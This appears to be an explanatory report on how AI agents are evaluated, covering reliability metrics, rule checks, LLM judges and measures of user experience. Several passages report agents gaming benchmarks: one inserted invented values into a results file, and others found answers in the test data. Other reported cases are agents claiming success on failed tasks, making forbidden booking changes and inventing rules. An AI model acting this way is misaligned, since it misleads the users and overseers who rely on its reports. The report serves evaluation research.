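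Agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators summarise repeated runs with two measures that have confusingly similar names. *Pass@k* is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in $k$ tries, and *pass^k* is the probability that it succeeds in all $k$. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

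An advertisement could truthfully quote very different success rates for the same agent. If the agent has a 70% chance of success on each of four independent tries ($p = 0.7$), its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@4) is $1 - 0.3^4$, or 99.2%, while its chance of succeeding all four times (pass^4) is $0.7^4$, or 24.0%.

These measures can also distinguish agents with the same average success rate. For example, one agent might have a 70% chance of solving each task, while another always solves the same seven out of ten and never solves the other three.

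| | 70% chance on every task | Always solves 7 of 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| At least once in four tries | 99.2% | 70% |
| All four tries | 24.0% | 70% |

If an agent consistently fails at the same three kinds of request, an airline could have its staff handle them, but this wouldn't work for an agent that fails at random.

In practice, evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the chance that $k$ runs drawn at random from those $n$ were all successes:

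$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs and $k = 2$, both runs succeed in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, which gives an estimate of 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but this shortcut overestimates consistency on average.

The appropriate measure depends on what happens to failed attempts. If a program can easily verify the result, as with some mathematical proofs, the user can run the agent several times and keep the attempt that works, so pass@k is informative. A customer who asks for a refund gets one attempt. The ordinary success rate is the share of such customers who get the right refund, and pass^k helps show whether the same request would get the same result on another day.

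The gap between the measures remains large for recent models. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran each task in its benchmark APEX-Agents 1.1 four times. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4, at 56.3%, although some other models had a higher pass@4. On some tasks, a model would make sense of a messy exchange of messages in one run and not look for the necessary information in another. Mercor had rewritten its tasks to specify them better, which raised scores overall but widened the gap between pass@4 and pass^4. Vague instructions therefore can't fully explain the inconsistent results.

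### Princeton's reliability evaluation

Princeton University's *Key Findings* covers the reliability of agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The benchmarks include GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and the airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in highly structured settings and barely noticeable gains on open-ended tasks. Every model showed a substantial gap between pass@k (succeeding in at least one of k attempts) and pass^k (succeeding in all k).

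Reliability in this evaluation includes whether an agent can predict its own failures, as well as whether it succeeds repeatedly. The researchers divide this predictive ability into calibration and discrimination. An agent is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, and it *discriminates* well if it is more confident on the tasks it will solve than on those it won't. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which results to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others.

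The agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stops responding, but some were sensitive to a harmless rewording of the instructions. This matters in practice because customers phrase the same request differently. A benchmark that uses only one wording for each request can miss this weakness, even if the evaluator runs it many times.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Consistency alone isn't a reason to prefer a smaller model, since an agent that fails every time is also consistent. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes no difference to a customer if either order is safe and leads to the right booking. Variation in the amount of computation is harder to dismiss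 because computation costs money.

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. The Princeton recommendations accept moderate reliability for a coding assistant whose output a person reviews, but treat a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures as unacceptable for an agent that works alone. That seems too strict as a general rule, since an agent that unpredictably fails to recommend a restaurant does little harm. The rule is reasonable for agents that handle refunds and charges, where mistakes were the most common safety violation in the evaluation.

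### How often researchers measure anything else

The best-known figures on what researchers measure come from Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, who searched for papers on evaluating agents from January 2023 to April 2025. Two reviewers screened 138 papers and kept 84. For each of several categories, they recorded whether a paper used at least one measure. According to the published totals, 83% of the papers used technical measures, 53% safety and governance measures, 30% human-centred measures and 30% economic impact measures. Only 15% used both technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed a system over time.

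Some of these totals can't be right if the rest of the analysis is. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also report results separately for academic and industry papers:

| | Academic papers | Industry papers | All papers, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical measures | 96% | 87% | 83% |
| Human-centred measures | 34% | 57% | 30% |
| Economic measures | 14% | 39% | 30% |

If the two groups make up the sample, the overall share must lie somewhere between the shares for the groups. For technical measures, with $a$ as the proportion of academic papers, it is:

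$$96a + 87(1-a)$$

This can't fall below 87, whatever the value of $a$, but the published total is 83. The total for human-centred measures, 30%, is also too low because it is less than both 34% and 57%. Only the economic figures are compatible.

The 15% figure is further off. If 96% of academic papers used technical measures and 34% used human-centred ones, at least $96 + 34 - 100 = 30\%$ must have used both. For industry papers, the minimum is $87 + 57 - 100 = 44\%$. At least 30% of the whole sample must therefore have used both, twice the published figure. The error may come from mixing up denominators, because the appendix gives shares of all the papers examined as well as shares of those that met a quality threshold. Until someone recounts the papers, the 15% is too uncertain to quote as an established result.

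The categories are also broader than their names suggest. A paper counted as technical if it reported speed or compared versions of a model, so that category covers more than task success. A paper counted as human-centred even if a language model had only imitated user satisfaction. The share of papers that measured real people's experience may therefore be lower than any of the human-centred figures.

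Technical measures were more common than human-centred ones in both academic and industry papers. They were also more standardised, since 72% of them referred to formal benchmarks, while only 18% of the human-centred measures used a validated instrument. This supports the claim that evaluators favour what is easy to automate, at least up to April 2025, but not the claim that hardly anyone combines technical and human-centred measures.

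### Whether the failures involved agents

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also describe systems that did well on technical measures and then failed in use. They define an agent as a system that breaks a goal into parts, adapts to its environment, uses tools and makes decisions with little human help. Few of the systems they name clearly fit this definition. DoctorBot was a self-diagnosis chatbot in China. The evidence that medical triage systems made little difference comes from a 2021 article about tools for detecting COVID. Air Canada's assistant gave a customer wrong information about fares, New York City's MyCity chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer. McDonald's tested a drive-through ordering system, which is closer to an agent, and in one viral video it added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order.

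For most of these systems, the review gives no benchmark score. It quotes typical accuracy for an industry and then describes a failure by a particular product, so a reader can't tell whether that product had ever scored well. Some of the sourcing is also careless. The review cites an article about health spending in 2025 for a 70–80% fall in projected returns, but its reference list dates the article to 2016.

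Even taken at face value, most of the cases are of systems that failed at their task rather than at something else. A wrong fare, illegal business advice and 260 unwanted McNuggets are all wrong results, and a more thorough test of task success, with awkward questions and noisy orders, could have caught them. The swearing chatbot is the clearest exception, because its fault was how it treated the customer.

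### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

In a later Epoch test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models' benchmark scores with the quality of their work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. When people graded the models' work by hand against the standard for Epoch's employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the full standard on any task.

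A buyer who relied on the index would have missed a large difference in how useful the two models were to Epoch. But the 17-point gap calls for some caution, because on an 11-task test like October's, each task is worth about nine points, so the gap is less than two tasks. The work also came from a single organisation with its own house style.

The difference may partly reflect the kinds of task in each test. An index averages over strengths and weaknesses, so two models can reach the same total in different ways. Lee gives an example from the previous generation in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on the software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. An employer who needs software and one who needs mathematics should read such an index differently,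 even if both care only about task success.

Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks also tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically for them. In their October test, models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded with information that it failed to communicate, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

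Grading by hand is slow, and having a language model apply the rubric would save money. But Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so an evaluator who used them as judges might have wrongly concluded that they were ready for the job.

### Better checks or more dimensions

These gaps show that a success score can be a very inaccurate measure of the quality of an agent's work, but not that evaluators need another dimension. If an ideal inspector would notice a fault, the remedy is a better check of success. This inspector has unlimited time and expertise and examines everything the agent delivered, but has no record of how the agent worked and never speaks to the customer.

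The inspector would notice that Fable's chart is cluttered and, after examining the data, that the conclusion of GPT-6 Astra's experiment is false. The inspector would also notice when code passes its tests but is unreadable or changes unrelated files, which would lead a maintainer to refuse it. Epoch's results are therefore good evidence for stricter grading but weak evidence for measuring behaviour or human experience. The Remote Labor Index is an example of stricter grading, since it still gives one verdict on the finished product.

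Reliability over repeated tries is part of task success. The evaluator applies the same check to more runs and reports both the average result and how much the results vary. An agent's ability to predict its own failure belongs under behaviour, because a person can use a warning only if the agent gives it before or during the work. The evaluator still needs the success scores to find out whether the warnings were accurate.

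Scoring correctness, clarity and style separately still has a practical benefit, because a developer whose agent receives only an overall fail learns little about what to repair. That supports reporting the rubric items separately, but all of them may describe only the finished product.

The case for measuring behaviour must rest on faults that a check of the finished work would miss. A coding agent might delete a database without permission and then restore it from a backup, leaving no trace in the files it hands over. Version A of the airline agent makes another such fault when it skips the customer's confirmation.

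## How an agent's behaviour is scored

A trajectory records faults that don't show in the finished work, such as deleting a database and then restoring it. To score an agent's behaviour, an evaluator must decide what to look for in the trajectory and what to compare it with. A program, a person or a language model then makes the comparison.

### Rule checks

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, sort an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and sending messages. They compare these actions with the written policy, with the data the agent retrieved and with each other, which gives four yes-or-no checks:

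- Policy compliance: did the agent's actions follow the rules?
- Policy faithfulness: did it describe the rules correctly?
- Execution consistency: had it really done what it said it had done?
- Data faithfulness: did the prices, dates and other details it gave match the data it had retrieved?

For a trajectory $\tau$ in which $A_t$ is what the agent does at step $t$, policy compliance is:

$$I_{pc}(\tau) = \mathbf{1}[A_t \text{ satisfies the policy at every step } t]$$

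A breach at any step reduces the score to 0, so longer tasks are harder to pass. If an agent has a 99% chance of keeping to the rules in each action, independently of its other actions, it gets through 30 actions without a breach only 74% of the time.

To apply this check to version A of the airline agent, a program would find the tool call that changes the booking and look for the customer's approval just before it. The call is easy to find, but approval is harder to recognise because a customer may write "yes", "go on then" or "fine, but only if it's free". Cao and colleagues use an LLM judge for this kind of reading.

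They applied their checks to *τ-bench* runs by three models. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes were what they call corrupt successes, meaning the agent got the right result but broke at least one requirement. The requirements were the four checks above, plus respecting the customer's stated preferences and answering their questions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes corrupt success from false success, in which the agent reports that it has finished the task but has failed. A check of the final state gives a corrupt success full marks. It fails a false success, but the score does not show that the agent also misinformed the customer.

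A count of violations can also exaggerate the problem. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had earned full marks on *τ²-Bench*. But across a larger set of the model's runs, 449 of 723 violations were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which a customer would hardly notice. An evaluator who adds up violations without considering what each rule is for may rank a harmless agent below a dangerous one.

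### Checklists

Evaluators often score an agent against a checklist. Anthropic's guide sketches one for an agent handling a frustrated customer's refund. A program checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and finished within ten turns. An LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

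Checklist items can come from the people who use the agent. Dong and colleagues derived 15 behaviours from the engineers' standing instructions and sorted them into four groups: adhering to standards and processes, ensuring code quality, solving problems effectively and collaborating with the user. Some of these behaviours can conflict. The engineers wanted an agent to infer their meaning from context, but also to ask when it was unsure. A checklist that rewards questions even when the answer was already in the code would favour an agent that interrupts constantly. Expectations also vary with the type of work, so a checklist for production software may not suit a quick prototype.

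Venkatesh uses a checklist for conversations between university students and an AI tutor. Readers judge whether the agent understood the student's purpose, stayed within the authority of its role, chose a suitable tone and repaired misunderstandings. On each item, the agent passes, fails softly if the lapse is partial or recoverable, or fails hard if a competent tutor would not have made the mistake. The repair item doesn't apply if nothing went wrong.

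Two of the conversations show why readers need to score behaviour separately from accuracy. In conversation 16, the agent answered factual questions well and corrected itself when the student pointed out an error, but it then wrote the student's response to a documentary. It failed as a tutor because the assignment was meant to assess the student's own reflection. In conversation 17, a student had installed version 1.0.0 of a programming library and kept getting errors. The agent read each error message, stayed on the problem and avoided lecturing, but it repeatedly recommended commands from before version 1.0, which could not work. A test of accuracy would probably catch the bad advice in conversation 17 and miss the problem in conversation 16, while the behaviour checklist would do the opposite.

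The verdict on conversation 16 is unfair in one respect, because the agent's instructions apparently told it only to be a "helpful assistant" and readers marked it against a standard nobody had given it. The result is no better for the student, but this suggests that the developers should fix the instructions before they blame the model. Venkatesh therefore recommends that teams write down what the role permits before they evaluate the agent.

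### Asking and confirming

An agent's questions are one of the easier parts of its behaviour to measure, because an evaluator can decide in advance what the agent needs to ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 130 requests that left out details, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can find the restaurant in the user's past bookings, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests, so a good agent asks about those two details and nothing else.

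For task $t$, let $U_t$ be the set of details that only the user can supply, $E_t$ the details in that set that the agent asks for, and $Q_t$ all its requests for information, including repeats. Then:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |U_t|} \qquad\qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |Q_t|}$$

Recall falls when the agent fails to ask for something it needs, and precision falls when it asks for something it doesn't need. If the agent asks which restaurant and what time, but not how many guests, it has obtained one of the two details it needs and one it doesn't, so recall and precision are both 50%.

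All seven agents asked too few questions. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, at 44.2%, while precision ranged from about 60% to 77% across the agents. Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but fully matched what the user wanted in only 47.7% of its tasks. When Ning and colleagues added a phase for asking questions, recall and task success rose but precision fell.

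Agents also seem to guess correctly sometimes. Kimi K3 asked for only 15.9% of the details that the user alone knew, yet it got 39.3% of the corresponding choices right. The two figures use different averages, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The researchers had also tried to prevent lucky guesses by choosing answers that differed from the apps' default settings. A lucky guess raises a success score as much as a well-chosen question does, but the user can rely only on an agent that asks.

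Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiBench*, measure the quality of questions more directly. They count a question as bad if it repeats something the agent already knows, concerns something the agent should decide itself, asks the user to choose without giving any options, or seeks permission for a trivial step. For each of $N$ tasks, let $K_i$ be the number of questions, $V_i$ the number of bad ones, $G_i$ the number of missing details and $F_i$ the number that the agent obtains through valid questions:

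$$\text{Dialogue compliance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{V_i}{K_i}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{Information gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F_i}{G_i}$$

An agent built on the small model Qwen-3-VL-8B scored 88.9% for dialogue compliance but only 2.4% for information gain. It rarely asked questions, but those it did ask were acceptable, a pattern that Sun and colleagues call "polite but lazy". The best agent on information gain scored 17.7%, with dialogue compliance of 73.7%. A developer who looked only at dialogue compliance would have chosen the agent that learned almost nothing. The formula for dialogue compliance also gives no value for a task on which the agent asks no questions, because $K_i$ is then zero.

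An LLM judge produced these scores. Three experts checked 100 of the runs, and the judge had identified 96% of the details that agents obtained through valid questions. The experts did not label which questions were bad, so the evidence for the dialogue compliance scores is weaker.

Neither benchmark's measures suit the airline's confirmation rule. Sun and colleagues give "Should I click the confirm button?" as an example of a trivial question, but the airline's policy requires a similar question before any change to a booking. The precision formula in *iPrefBench* would probably also penalise that question, since the customer has already supplied the details. An evaluator who wants an agent to ask few questions but always confirm changes needs to check for confirmation separately.

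### What the logs of 21,730 runs revealed

Rule checks find only the faults that someone thought to look for. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) also had a language model search 2,184 transcripts for unexpected behaviour. The transcripts came from four of the nine benchmarks on which they tested nine models, in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026).

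Some agents took shortcuts that could earn them undeserved marks. On one benchmark, agents have to reproduce the results of a research paper by running its code. After the code failed, one agent edited the file to insert invented values. Another guessed the results from what it already knew. In eight cases on a web research benchmark, agents found an answer in the published test data or in a paper online, though they didn't always use it.

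Other agents made mistakes that would have cost customers money. In the airline tasks from *τ-bench*, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method. A wrong charge changes the database, so a check of the final state should fail the run, but the agent then gets the same zero as one that makes no booking. Similarly, a customer would much rather have an agent that declines to answer than one that leaks their credit card details, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the two score the same.

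The payment cases are examples and don't show how common such mistakes are. They came from an agent whose instructions contained examples from the test itself. The team found this leak through the log search, after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and discarded the agent's scores. The leak makes the agent's success rate meaningless, but it seems unlikely to have caused the wrong charges.

Kapoor and colleagues checked some of the cases that the language model had flagged. People agreed with the model on 87% of 49 cases on one benchmark, all 31 on another and 94% of 36 on the airline tasks. This shows that most of the flagged faults were real, but it doesn't show how many faults the model missed.

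### How well language models judge behaviour

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found that missed faults can be a serious problem. The study scored the same 2,160 runs from the airline and retail parts of *τ²-Bench* in four ways. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each attempted 90 tasks three times under four sets of safeguards. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and required actions with the correct ones. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded, then did so again with the airline's or shop's policy in its instructions. Finally, a simple rule compared two facts about each run:

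| | Agent changed the database | Agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task calls for no change | Forbidden change | Correct refusal |

When the judge without the policy scored a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of the 2,160 runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the benchmark's check.

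The judge's high consistency is less impressive given how often it passed runs, which the published counts imply was about 96% of the time. A judge that passed runs at random at that rate would agree with itself about 92% of the time. Passing every run would have matched the benchmark on 53.4% of them, almost as often as the real judge did. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem with two small judges. One repeated its own scores 97.3% of the time and the other 92.3%, but the more consistent judge tracked human ratings less closely.

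Disagreement with the benchmark does not prove that the judge was wrong. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 runs by hand without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. In 11 of these runs, the agent had made a change that it should not have made. In a typical case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel, the agent cancelled it, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11 runs. Long transcripts had reached it in shortened form, so Im repeated the test with complete ones and added two stronger models:

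| Scoring method | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule was certain to get all 11 runs right, because Im included a run only if the agent changed the database in a task that called for no change, which is what the rule tests. A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The rule identified 24 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy identified 34, but Sol also marked more of the correct runs as failures. In most of the runs the rule missed, a change was necessary but the agent got its content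 or timing wrong.

To apply the rule, someone must also specify in advance whether each request should lead to a change. An airline could do this for a known set of test tasks, but for live requests it would have to work out whether each customer qualifies. The benchmark's own scoring also marked all 11 runs as failures, so these cases show the risk of replacing a good check of the final state with an LLM judge, which is tempting for a company that has no list of correct final states. They do not show that a good final-state check is insufficient.

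When the strongest judge was given the policy, it marked 40 of the 55 correct runs as failures. Cao and colleagues may therefore have found more corrupt successes than there were, because their judge, GPT-5, also had the policy in its instructions. Their judge may have been more accurate, though, since it was given information about the correct solution too, and the team read 131 cases by hand.

People also found it difficult to judge whether an agent had followed the policy. Im and the colleague at first agreed on 65% of the runs. Agreement rose to 74% after they decided to call a run compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes on the way. None of the four scoring methods in the main test matched their final policy labels as well as calling every run compliant would have. But the new definition leaves out much of what this report calls behaviour,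 so the result provides little evidence about whether a judge can recognise risky actions that an agent later corrected.

The study is also limited because the agents were 2025 models, all the judges came from OpenAI, and 11 runs are too few for a precise error rate. The judge also had to give one overall verdict, whereas Kapoor and colleagues asked narrower questions, such as whether the agent's final tool call contained a wrong detail. Narrow questions may be easier to answer reliably. An airline that wants to use an LLM judge should test it on both runs with known faults and correct runs, since a judge can do very well on one group and very badly on the other.

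### Whether the path should count

Anthropic's objection to prescribing an exact sequence of tool calls also applies to some measures of behaviour. Sun and colleagues, for example, compare an agent's actions with a path that a person recorded, and give credit only for important steps that appear in the same sequence. An agent that chooses the drink before the burger could lose marks even though it orders the same meal. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, also advises against rigid sequences on complex tasks.

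A stronger form of the objection is that the steps an agent takes matter only through their results. If skipping the confirmation is harmful, some customers will end up on the wrong flight and the success rate will fall. With enough runs, a separate score for confirmation would be redundant.

In practice, evaluators rarely have enough runs to detect rare harm. Suppose that skipping the confirmation causes a serious mistake once in 500 bookings. If an evaluator runs 50 tasks four times each, there is a 67% chance that no such mistake will occur:

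$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{200} \approx 0.67$$

But a rule check would detect the missing confirmation in the first run. The test environment may also leave out the people the behaviour would harm. An agent that looks up another passenger's details without a reason does not change the booking, and the other passenger is not part of the test and cannot complain.

Some behaviour is also wrong even if no harm follows. A customer is entitled to decide whether to spend their money, so an agent that charges them without asking has wronged them even if they would have agreed. An agent that invents a rule to get a customer to drop a request has deceived them, even if the real policy would have ruled the request out. People who think only consequences matter may reject this argument, but they still have reason to score such behaviour because it occasionally causes harm.

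The reply supports scoring whether an agent stays within limits on what it may do, but not whether it follows a prescribed route. Google's guide similarly recommends checking whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely".

Checks of the result can also mark valid alternatives as failures. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in *τ²-Bench* because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the task's author had expected. Whether this was good behaviour depends partly on whose interests count. The customer was better off, but an airline might not want an agent that looks for ways around its rules.

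## How the experience of the people involved is measured

Evaluators can ask the people an agent served about their experience through ratings, questionnaires and interviews. They can also count how often those people had to do things that probably took effort, such as correcting the agent.

### Ratings and questionnaires

A rating given straight after a piece of work is easy to collect and refers to something the person has just seen. But a developer who gives a coding agent two stars may dislike the code, the long wait or the tone of the messages, and the rating doesn't show which. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *KOLAB*, reduced this problem by collecting separate ratings for the collaboration and for the quality of the output. They recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations as they worked with agents on problems from their own jobs. The professionals gave the collaboration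 5 out of 5 in 54.9% of sessions and 4 in another 29.7%. When ratings bunch at the top like this, a better agent has little room to score higher, and an evaluator needs many ratings to detect a difference.

For more detail, evaluators can use a validated questionnaire, whose questions researchers have already tested. A well-known one is NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire from the US space agency, on which people rate a task's mental demand, time pressure and frustration, among other things. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, used it with 24 simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. They randomly assigned people to work alone or with a chatbot, and asked a separate group to predict the results:

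| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted effort (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort (7-point scale) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |
| Predicted time | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Measured time | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |

People found the tasks easier with AI, although the time saving was too small to distinguish from zero. Timing the tasks would not have revealed this benefit, and an evaluator who relied only on the questionnaire might have assumed that people also worked faster.

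In another study by the same team, people chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who worked alone reported slightly less effort than those who used it (1.99 compared with 2.11). One likely reason is that people did the easier tasks themselves. An evaluator comparing two agents by questionnaire should therefore assign people to them at random.

Trust questionnaires measure how much people feel they can rely on a system. Customers should not trust an agent that reports bookings it never made, so a high score isn't necessarily good, and the evaluator has to compare it with how often the agent is right. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) cites consistent evidence that people lose trust in robots after failures, but customers can only lose trust over failures they notice.

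Researchers who study robots and other artificial agents have many questionnaires to choose from but rarely reuse one another's, which makes their results hard to compare. Even a long questionnaire (one has 90 items) covers only what its author thought to include. Axelsson and colleagues suggest adding vignettes, short written accounts of particular interactions that went wrong. In one of theirs, a robot in a supermarket recommended a wine but could not tell the customer where to find it. The customer had to search two shelves, got frustrated and picked a different bottle. The vignette explains the frustration, which a low rating would not, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

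Interviews can also uncover problems behind a good result. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The participants said aloud what they thought was happening, filled in a standard usability questionnaire and answered questions afterwards. They mostly completed the deliberately simple tasks and were generally impressed. But they struggled with the far too many messages the agents sent and with having to trust the agents before they had reason to. A developer needs to know about both problems, and an overall usability score doesn't separate them.

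### Traces of effort

Researchers can use records of conversations to measure users' effort, even when users skip the questionnaire. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) measure effort by how often users have to enforce a preference, such as wanting the key points at the end of each answer. They also report conversation length and whether the user's final answer was correct. An airline could similarly count how often customers using version A of its agent repeat details they have already given.

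The number of times a customer corrects an agent is objective, but using it to measure effort assumes that each correction takes about the same effort. One correction may take three words and another a long explanation. A patient customer may also correct the agent five times while an impatient one gives up after the first correction, so the count would show less effort for the customer who had the worse experience.

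The simulated users in the benchmark correct the agent instead of giving up when it violates a preference, and they make no progress on the problem until it complies. This rule makes the number of corrections easy to interpret, but it also makes the three measures depend on one another, because each violation uses up part of a conversation that can last at most ten turns. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people may find an answer useful even if they dislike its style. In a study with 19 people, who had three sessions each, they found that an agent with a memory for preferences improved collaboration with real users too.

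Evaluators can also look at what people do with an agent's work. In KOLAB, annotators labelled 692 responses by professionals to agents' output. The professionals adopted the output as it was in 65.9% of cases, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%. Much of this work happened outside the chat. An architect, for example, took a floor plan from Claude and rebuilt parts of it in a design program, where Claude could not see the changes. These labels help show whether the output was useful, but they don't clearly show what the experience was like, because a professional may rework a good draft because it deserves the effort or accept a mediocre one because the deadline is close.

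Language models are still poor at inferring satisfaction from these recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the professionals' ratings of the collaboration, and GPT-6's had a correlation of 0.38, where 1 means identical rankings. Hayati and colleagues found that models predicted too many high ratings. A model that always predicted 5 would be correct for 54.9% of the sessions but would never identify an unhappy user.

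### Predicting the missing ratings

Few people answer even a single question. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) developed PULSE, a method that combines users' ratings with predictions of the missing ones. They applied it to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in more than 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users. Some of the researchers work for OpenHands, though they compared versions of their own agent rather than rival products.

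Whenever the agent finished a piece of work, the chat window invited the user to rate the work from one to five stars. If a user gave several ratings in a session, the researchers averaged them. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, and the mean rating was 4.07 stars.

The researchers then described each session by 15 features. A language model inferred nine of these from the user's messages, including the user's mood and whether the agent had misunderstood the request or left the work unfinished. A program extracted the other six from the log. These were the number of messages the user sent and whether the session included certain actions, such as a "push", which uploads code to the shared project. The researchers used the rated sessions to train a random forest to predict the rating from the features. A random forest is a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees.

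Individual predictions were not very accurate. On sessions held out from training, the random forest was wrong by about one star on average, and its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.29. Three language models given the full record did worse, with average errors of 1.70 to 2.05 stars. Their ratings also tended to be lower than the users' ratings, whereas those from the models in KOLAB were too high. Because the direction of the bias varies, an evaluator needs some real ratings to correct for it.

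PULSE uses the rated sessions for this correction too. For one version of the agent, let $n$ be the number of rated sessions and $N$ the number of unrated ones. $Y_i$ is the user's rating of session $i$, $f(X_i)$ is the prediction for that same session, and $f(\tilde{X}_j)$ is the prediction for an unrated session $j$. The estimate of average satisfaction is:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i)\right)$$

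The first term is the average of the ratings. The bracket is the average prediction for unrated sessions minus the average prediction for rated ones. Suppose users gave an average of 4.0 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.2 for these rated sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. The rated sessions then seem to have gone better than the rest by 0.3 stars, and with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate falls to 3.7. If every prediction is half a star too high, the estimate doesn't change, because the error appears in both averages and cancels out. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the predictions count. The researchers calculate it from the data, and it approaches zero if the predictions are useless.

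To compare two versions, they subtract one estimate from the other and calculate a 95% confidence interval:

$$\hat{\mu}_1 - \hat{\mu}_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}_2^2}{n_2}}$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the variance in the ratings that the predictions do not account for. Better predictions make this variance smaller and the interval narrower.

### How much PULSE gains

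Chen and colleagues report that PULSE narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average across four comparisons. The published intervals imply that the reduction ranged from about 6% for a change to the agent's memory to 69% for showing users the agent's plan. When the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, the ratings alone were inconclusive, with an interval from −4.0 to 11.8 percentage points. With PULSE, the interval was 2.0 to 8.1 points in favour of Sonnet 4.

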